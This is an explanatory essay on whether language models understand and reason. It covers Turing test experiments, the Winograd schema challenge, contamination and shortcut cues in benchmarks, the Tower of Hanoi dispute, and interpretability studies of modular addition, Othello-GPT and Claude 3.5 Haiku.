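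The transcripts suggest what that is. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something any AI would know. Turing had expected questions about chess and arithmetic, but answering those too well now reveals that a witness is a machine. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

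Superficial style might be enough for a machine to pass. Jones and Bergen argue that it could not be, because the machine has to seem more human than at least half of the people it competes against. But if interrogators give too much weight to slang, a machine that uses it can beat a person who doesn't. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen themselves allow that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

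### Longer games and other languages

Other researchers doubted that five minutes was long enough. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and 36 of their 37 interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine, after about 14 minutes on average. They also ran the game with a man and a woman, as Turing's criterion requires, and only 43% of interrogators in that version were right. They concluded that the model had clearly failed.

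Jones and Bergen then repeated their own experiment with games of exactly 15 minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama 3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The time limit therefore can't be the whole reason for the different results. The model and its prompt probably mattered more, since Temtsin and colleagues used an older model and told it to answer formally, in no more than two sentences.

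The persona prompt raised another doubt, because researchers had written it and may have supplied the insight into how people behave. Bergen said that the models could appear human but might be less able to work out how to do so. A newer model seems to have worked that out. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game that their human participants received and had it write its own prompt. They ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to fail, because there is much less training text in Finnish than in English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

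With so few judges, the true success rate could be nearly two thirds, so this result doesn't show that Finns can do no better than chance. It is more useful as evidence of how people judge. Judges who relied on style, for example by taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, were wrong more often than right. Judges did somewhat better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

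In early 2026, speech was harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time.

### The councilmen and the demonstrators

In his 1972 account of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd used this sentence to show how much a reader has to know: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit.

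Levesque turned the example into a test that he hoped would be easier to mark than Turing's and harder to cheat. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, one sentence says that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and the other says because it is too small. The program sees one sentence from the pair, chosen at random, and has to say what "it" is. A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always picking the nearest noun, will give the same answer for both sentences and be right for only one, so on average it will score 50%.

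Levesque also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by association. A sentence about a racing car overtaking a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be too easy, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. With guesses, fixed rules and simple associations ruled out, common sense seemed to be the only way left to answer correctly.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, several of whom had built or promoted the test, trace programs' progress on it in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Six programs entered its only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58% in a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions. The first program to beat chance on the schemas themselves got 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% with a language model. By November another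 group had reached 90.1%, close to the human score of about 95%, with a language model that had extra training on a large collection of similar puzzles.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but was not an adequate test of common sense. They said they had been wrong to assume that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people use it. Flaws in some of the schemas can't explain how programs beat the test. Other researchers found that simple associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set, but a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. A better reason for doubt was that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for their choice.

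Several people had predicted the outcome. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, warned Ernest Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Eduard Hovy, a language researcher, said the same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan's result proved him right.

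The verdict on the test is convincing, especially since it came from people who had wanted the test to work, but it doesn't show that today's models lack common sense. Much of the evidence concerned models trained specifically on pronoun puzzles, and Kocijan and colleagues noted that it might not apply to other models. They suggested better tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Current models do both and can explain why the trophy doesn't fit, so anyone who still doubts their common sense needs other evidence.

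### How much a pass can prove

A pass is evidence of understanding only if a machine that understands is more likely to pass than one that merely imitates. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a certain machine understands stories and that it only imitates understanding. They expect a machine that understands to pass a story test 95% of the time, and an imitator to pass it 80% of the time. Dividing 0.95 by 0.80 gives the *likelihood ratio*, about 1.19, and a simple rule then says how far a pass should change their mind:

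odds after the pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

Even odds become 1.19 to 1, a probability of 54%, so the machine's pass is almost no evidence that it understands. If an imitator would pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and the same pass raises even odds to 19 to 1, or 95%.

The easy test is more informative when a machine fails it. A machine that understands would fail 5% of the time and an imitator 20% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability that the machine understands from 50% to 20%. A sceptic can therefore consistently give a lot of weight to a failure on some test and very little to a pass on the same one.

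More tests help, but slowly if each one is weak. Five passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise the probability from 50% to about 70%, and only if the tests were independent. Five sets of pronoun puzzles would not be independent, because whatever lets an imitator pass one set probably lets it pass them all.

It is difficult to estimate how often an imitator would pass. In Turing's game, interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games and chose the real person in the other 77%. If ELIZA were the only kind of imitator, being taken for the human in one game would have a ratio of 77 to 23, or about 3.3. But a far better imitator might exist, and nobody has a program that is trained like a modern language model but that everyone agrees understands nothing. Believers and sceptics can therefore accept all of Jones and Bergen's results and still use very different numbers in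 the calculation.

In 2011, an imitator seemed to have little chance of passing a test made of Winograd schemas, because people had in mind programs that guessed or followed simple rules. That estimate later changed because they hadn't allowed for a program that had learned from billions of words. But it would be circular to raise the estimate just because language models pass, since that assumes they are imitators, which is the very question in dispute. A critic needs separate evidence that a machine that passed lacks the ability, such as failure when the same knowledge is needed in another form. The models that chose the right noun but gave the wrong explanation provided some evidence of this kind.

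A good test can also get worse over time. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies this law to AI. When Levesque proposed his schemas, nobody had trained a program on thousands of similar puzzles. After the schemas became a famous challenge, researchers had a reason to train programs that way, and a high score became easier to get without broad common sense.

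### When is it fair to change the test?

Believers see a pattern in which a machine passes a test and sceptics then say the test never measured intelligence. Béchard makes this charge in the title of his article, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. As Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarises his argument, someone from 1995 might consider today's AI superhuman, yet GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test "barely made the news". In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) criticise as dogma hypotheses that are revised after every success, "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements".

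The reply is that people learn what a test measures partly by seeing what passes it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives both accounts and suggests that revised tests may reflect a better understanding of intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus answers Chen and colleagues that success on benchmarks does not by itself entail general intelligence. He also co-wrote the paper on the Winograd test's defeat.

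Both accounts are true of some people, so we need a way to tell them apart. Changing the test is fair if the critic has independent evidence that a machine can pass the old one without the ability in question, and says in advance what result on the new test would count as success. It is an evasion if the critic's only new information is that a machine has passed. The critic should also apply the new standard to people, because a test of ordinary understanding that most people would fail is too strict.

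Chess is the clearest case. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess soon lost its standing as a test of general intelligence. That was fair, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could not play draughts or hold a conversation. The objection also predated the victory, since Lighthill had credited the play of chess programs in 1973 mainly to the people who devised their scoring formulas. But it also meant that people who had thought chess required general intelligence had been wrong about chess. Kocijan and colleagues overlook these people when they write as if nobody had believed this, on the ground that most people don't excel at chess.

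It was also fair to drop the Winograd schemas as a test, because Hofstadter had warned about them eight years before models solved them, researchers found independent evidence that the successful models' knowledge was patchy, and Kocijan and colleagues named harder tests. But critics who agreed in 2022 that open questions about long documents would be a better measure should either give current models credit for answering them or show how a machine without common sense could do so.

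Critics of Turing's game who say that interrogators are too easily impressed can point to ELIZA's score of 23% and to how much a prompt changed GPT-4.5's results. They have good reason to ask for expert judges, longer games and harder questions, but they should say beforehand what score would be enough. Temtsin and colleagues set such a standard when they adopted Turing's own comparison with the man and the woman. Anyone who cited GPT-4-Turbo's failure in their experiment as evidence against machine intelligence should accept a newer model's success under the same rules as evidence for it.

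Believers also can't treat the game as decisive when a machine wins and as a poor measure when it loses. Chen and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by giving the game a modest role. According to Johnson, they put adequate conversation at the lowest of three levels of evidence, below expert performance in several fields and revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Searle never accepted that behaviour could settle whether a machine understands, so he can't be accused of changing his criteria when machines pass tests. For the same reason, the mistakes of current models don't support his argument.

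## Do language models reason, or recall similar examples?

A model that answers a question correctly may have worked out the answer or recalled it from a similar question in its training data. Researchers try to tell which by changing a problem so that recall gives a wrong answer but reasoning still gives the right one. For example, a model that has only memorised that three 20-cent pencils and a 50-cent eraser cost $1.10 will get the total wrong when the pencils cost 30 cents, but a model that multiplies and adds will get it right. A drop in accuracy after such a change is evidence of recall only if the new problem is no harder in other ways, and much of the argument has been about whether the new problems were harder.

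### Clever Hans and the word "not"

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten showed crowds a horse, Clever Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know themselves. Hans, who had usually been right, now answered correctly less than one time in ten. Pfungst discovered that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and unintentionally straightened up when the count reached the answer. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them move. This shortcut worked for any sum, as long as the questioner knew the answer.

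Language models can find shortcuts in text that people overlook. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, of National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, examined a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT, an early language model, had scored 77% on it, three points below the average for untrained people. Each question gives a claim, a reason and two further statements, and the program must choose the statement that makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The two statements are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that they all do. The first is correct, because people can avoid Google only if the alternatives don't lead back to it.

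When only one of the two statements contained the word "not", that statement was correct 61% of the time. BERT scored as high as 71% when Niven and Kao hid the claim and the reason, which should have made the questions unanswerable. They then added a copy of every question with the claim reversed, so that the other statement became correct. This made such cues useless, and BERT's best score fell to 53%, where guessing would give 50%, because its earlier, nearly human score had come almost entirely from the cues.

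### Questions a model has already seen

BERT learned these cues from extra training on examples of the same test. Current models usually take a test without such training, so they are less likely to learn its quirks, but their training data may include the questions and answers from the Web, a problem called contamination. GSM8K, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2021, contains more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. To check for contamination, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about a thousand similar problems in 2024 and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models scored almost the same. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but it did not explain the success of the best models.

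Other evidence is less direct. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results from two years of an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, but models did better on the 2024 questions, which had been public for longer. Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar pattern in tests of whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. GPT-4 matched or beat people on published tests, but fell about 10 points behind them on new ones that researchers wrote from scratch.

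A model can also benefit from having seen many similar questions, even if it has never seen the one on the test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that how well the leading models reason still depends on how well their training covered the subject, and that this has created new forms of contamination. It's hard to say where such contamination begins, because students prepare in much the same way when they do hundreds of practice problems.

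### New numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) made the best-known attempt to rule out recall of school math problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with blanks, then used software to fill the blanks in 50 different ways. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

They also made some problems longer. One asks for the cost of a phone call at 60 cents a minute, falling to 50 cents after ten minutes. The longest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills above $10. Other versions include an irrelevant detail. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

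| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically. As further evidence, they tested models after showing them eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant detail. Several models still made the mistake.

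The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for this conclusion. A score of 87% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the smaller models with a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change, and in half of those the effect disappeared after accounting for the larger numbers in the new problems. In two models, the researchers could find no explanation except learned patterns. The finding never applied to the best models, since GPT-4o had lost almost nothing.

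The drop caused by irrelevant details was much larger, and the retest did not cover it. Some of these problems were unclear. In one, the solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might reasonably think the donation mattered. Children also tend to use every number they are given. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. Most calculated an age from those numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had no human scores to compare with the models' scores.

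The kiwi problem has been public since 2024, so a current model's correct answer to it is weak evidence of reasoning. But distractions still hurt models' performance in related tests. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) measured how well agents handled misleading or irrelevant information while using tools to complete tasks. In most settings, reasoning models handled it worse than models that answer directly, and they often invented explanations that made the information seem sensible.

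Researchers can also change the model's written reasoning instead of the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time, while models trained with rewards to reason depended more on their steps. When an answer doesn't depend on the written steps, a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence of how the model reached it. The model may have recalled the answer, or it may have done an easy calculation internally before writing anything.

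### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method unchanged, so a model could succeed with a memorised method. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules instead. They called the resulting problems *counterfactual tasks* because each one departs from an assumption that people normally make. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column from the right counts nines. In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100, because 7 + 2 makes one nine with nothing left over, and carrying that one gives 1 + 2 + 6, which makes nine again in the next column.

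GPT-4 got 98.2% of addition problems right in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9. It could say which number comes next in base 9 about 90% of the time, so it had not simply ignored the instruction to use that base. It also did worse on most of the ten other tasks when their usual rules were changed. When the knights and bishops swapped places on a chessboard, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 88% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy at predicting the output of Python programs fell from 74% to 25% in an imaginary version of the language that counts from 1 instead of 0.

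GPT-4 did better at sums in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ordinary base 10. Familiarity explains this pattern, because programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so those bases appear more often in training data. Base 9 sums could be harder than base 10 sums because they have more digits on average, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16.

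Recall doesn't explain everything either. GPT-4 got more than a third of two-digit sums in base 9 right, while someone guessing would almost never be right, because there are well over a hundred possible answers. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, it got 88% right. Wu and colleagues concluded that the same model can both reason and recite.

Their tasks only change a stated rule. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) also tested models on school problems where they must first infer an unstated quantity from what happened, then work out what would have happened otherwise. GPT-4o scored 69% on these, compared with 93% when it only had to apply a change.

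Newer models do better at the arithmetic, at least in how they set it out. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints sample answers in which small reasoning models add 66 and 50 in base 7 column by column. They note that 6 + 5 is eleven, or one seven and four left over, and reach the correct answer, 146. These few samples don't show how often the models succeed, but adding by column is the general procedure that Wu and colleagues were looking for.

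Recent models still answer less accurately when data contradict familiar facts. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered databases to contradict well-known facts, then asked models the same questions about the original and altered versions. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when the answer was a single entry in a table. On the altered databases, it scored 10 points lower on questions that required combining tables and 19 points lower on the hardest questions. Stronger models' scores also fell, but by less. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, open-ended questions about the consequences of imagined changes to the world. All six were far from perfect, although they did better on questions about science and technology.

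### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Apple researchers started a much more public dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, discs are stacked by size on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs need 7 moves, eight need 255, and ten need 1,023.

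Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, to write out every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and checked the moves with a simulator. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or more. Near that point they also began writing less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure made hardly any difference.

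Success also didn't depend only on how many moves a puzzle needed. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, but failed after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. In that puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of larger river crossings because these were rare on the Web. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

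Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus. Some of the river crossings had no solution, since six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. They later dropped those cases, but pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs, which can cross.

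Lawsen also attributed the failures to limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution with 12 discs but not 13. The limit can't explain failures at eight discs, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. In a revised reply, Lawsen acknowledged that the failures came well before the limit, but suggested that models chose to cut their answers short, and cited one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long".

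Occasional slips could also explain the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the number of discs. It would complete the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in about 73% of attempts (0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73). The figure falls to 28% for seven discs, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. However, Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 discs but before move 50 with 12, whereas a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move on average. DeepSeek-R1 also failed when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of tokens.

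In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long, but it still began to fail at around eight discs. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These crossings are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one can bring the boat back, over and over. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The study therefore confirmed Apple's result on the Tower of Hanoi but overturned much of its result on river crossings.

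Lawsen had several models write a program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues answered that standard solutions are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They were right about that, since the puzzle is a common textbook exercise in programming.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model a rule for choosing the next move, asked for one move at a time, and took repeated votes on each. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. People had supplied the plan, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could find one. But it showed that failure at eight discs was not a fixed limit on what a system built from language models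 can carry out.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, makes another criticism, which doesn't involve long procedures. Its title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, by recognising examples, writing new ones or editing text to fit.

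The study measured failure on a scale from 0, meaning no mistakes, to 1, meaning no better than chance. The models averaged 0.55 for recognising examples, which means they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, and 0.40 for writing and editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

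Mancoridis and colleagues argued that human exams are a poor test of language models because a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. A few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. For example, someone who can define a haiku can normally recognise one. If a model can give the definition and still fail in ways no person would, its correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding.

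This seems right as a warning about exams, but it doesn't show that the models didn't understand the concepts at all. They did much better than chance at using them. People also apply rules badly that they know, as when they learn a foreign language, although few would explain what a rhyme is and then fail to recognise one. The problem was also smaller in some reasoning models. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge their own examples, GPT-4o often contradicted itself, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely did.

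### What does a failure prove?

A failure may be a lapse in performance rather than a lack of competence, in the terms the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Keller and Eisenmann think critics overlook this kind of difference when they conclude from a model's failures that it lacks an ability altogether. They think such abilities come in degrees, in both people and machines.

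People also rely on familiar content. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked students whether conclusions followed logically from given statements. One problem said that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Students accepted 71% of the believable invalid conclusions and 10% of the unbelievable ones. They accepted 89% of the believable valid conclusions and 56% of the unbelievable ones. Belief strongly affected their answers, but so did logic, since they accepted valid conclusions more often whether or not they were believable. GPT-4's results in unfamiliar number bases show a similar mix, so reliance on familiar material doesn't prove that a model can't reason.

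People also make mistakes in long procedures, and few could recite 255 disc moves without one. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model solving the seven-disc puzzle made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It then made another 40 invalid moves and declared the puzzle finished at move 63 of the 127 needed. The first error looks like an ordinary lapse. Continuing without noticing seems less like a human mistake, because a person moving real discs would see that something was wrong.

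Anyone could dismiss any failure as a lapse in performance, so that claim needs testing. A tester can remove the suspected obstacle without supplying the ability in question, and see whether the failure disappears. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at it would believe the label. Other researchers later found that models made far fewer such mistakes when the question stated that a person can see into a transparent bag, so much of the trouble had been with knowledge about bags rather than with keeping track of beliefs.

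The 16 worked examples that raised GPT-4's score in base 9 are less conclusive, because they may have taught it the method as well as prompting it to use one it had already learned. In the Tower of Hanoi, supplying the procedure didn't help, so the difficulty was in carrying it out, not finding it. Shojaee and colleagues count reliable execution as part of reasoning, while their critics mostly treat it as clerical work, so the two sides can accept the same results and still disagree about whether they show a failure of reasoning.

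Repeating a question can also help separate lapses from missing abilities. Random slips produce different wrong answers, so a majority vote among many attempts will usually remove them, as it did with the 20 discs. If a model subtracts the five small kiwis on nearly every attempt, the majority answer will still be wrong.

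## What do researchers find inside the models?

Two programs can give the same answers but reach them in different ways. For example, there are only 100 sums of two single digits, so a program that has stored all of them will match a program that adds, and testing their answers can't tell them apart. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the calculation itself. They can record every number in it, change any of them and run the rest again, which nobody can do with a human brain.

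The numbers inside a network are hard to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to recover a network's procedure from its numbers.

### Reading a network and changing it

A model's *activations* are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. To find out whether the activations contain particular information, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts the right answer from the activations alone, and then test it on new inputs. They also train a probe on a network with random weights for comparison, because a probe can sometimes learn to compute the answer from traces of the input that remain in the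 activations.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a thermometer on the kitchen wall shows roughly whether the oven is on, but the oven would work just as well without it. Researchers therefore also alter the activations to represent something else, let the model finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

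### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out almost the whole procedure it used. Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock that runs from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate their order or size. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

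The network had learned to turn each number into an angle on a circle. For a number a, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and combines the angles of two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

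It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50, the answer 37 differs from the sum by 150 − 37 = 113 steps, which is exactly k full turns, so it scores 1.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one, 37. If k is 14, the answer 45 scores 0.998, because it is 8 steps from 37 and 8 × 14 = 112, almost a full turn of 113. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores, which widens the gap. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

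Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse. Keeping only those five lowered the network's loss by 70%, so the rest had just been adding noise.

Nanda and colleagues also traced how the method developed. After about 1,400 passes through the training examples, the network had memorised them but failed on other sums. Its scores barely changed until about pass 9,400, after which its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different stages, they found that the network had come to depend on them more and more during the flat period, even for sums it had memorised. The general method was therefore in place before the scores improved, and they improved when the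 network shed its memorised answers. The network shed them because training also penalised large weights, and the circle method needs smaller weights than memorised answers do. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks never switched from memorised answers to the general method.

Anyone who tested the network halfway through training would have concluded from its scores that it could only memorise. However, this network had only one layer and a single task, and analysing it took a lot of manual work. Other networks may not add the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier evidence that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same sums.

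Researchers can also mistake a simple method for a complicated one. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been analysing them with a mathematical tool suited to addition. The right tool showed that the networks convert multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

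### A board that nobody described

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of squares played, as arbitrary symbols, with no information about the board, colours or rules. Its top choice in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. This copy chose illegal moves 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

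A probe could tell from the activations whether a square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations to change one disc on this internal board. After the edit, the model's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.12 moves on average; the difference would have been 2.68 if the edit had no effect. Edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, which memory of past games can't explain.

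Li and colleagues could read the board only with a fairly complicated probe. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. When they looked for that instead, the simplest kind of probe was right 99.6% of the time. They also found that the internal board doesn't fully explain how the network picks legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves before it has finished computing the board. They suggested that it has a simpler method for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves.

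Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. Training data seem to matter more than the choice of model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, checked whether two openings that lead to the same position also lead to the same predicted moves. Othello-GPT did well, but a version trained on championship games usually failed. It had seen only about 112,000 games, and strong players avoid most legal moves, so it had much less evidence of what the rules allow.

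### Inside a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network, easier to interpret, to reproduce part of the model's computation. This network uses 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often match an idea a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, then tested this account by changing activations in Claude itself.

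When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers Austin. Researchers traced the model's internal steps and found a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento. They also found a direct association between Dallas and Austin, so the model was both recalling a stored link and reasoning in two steps.

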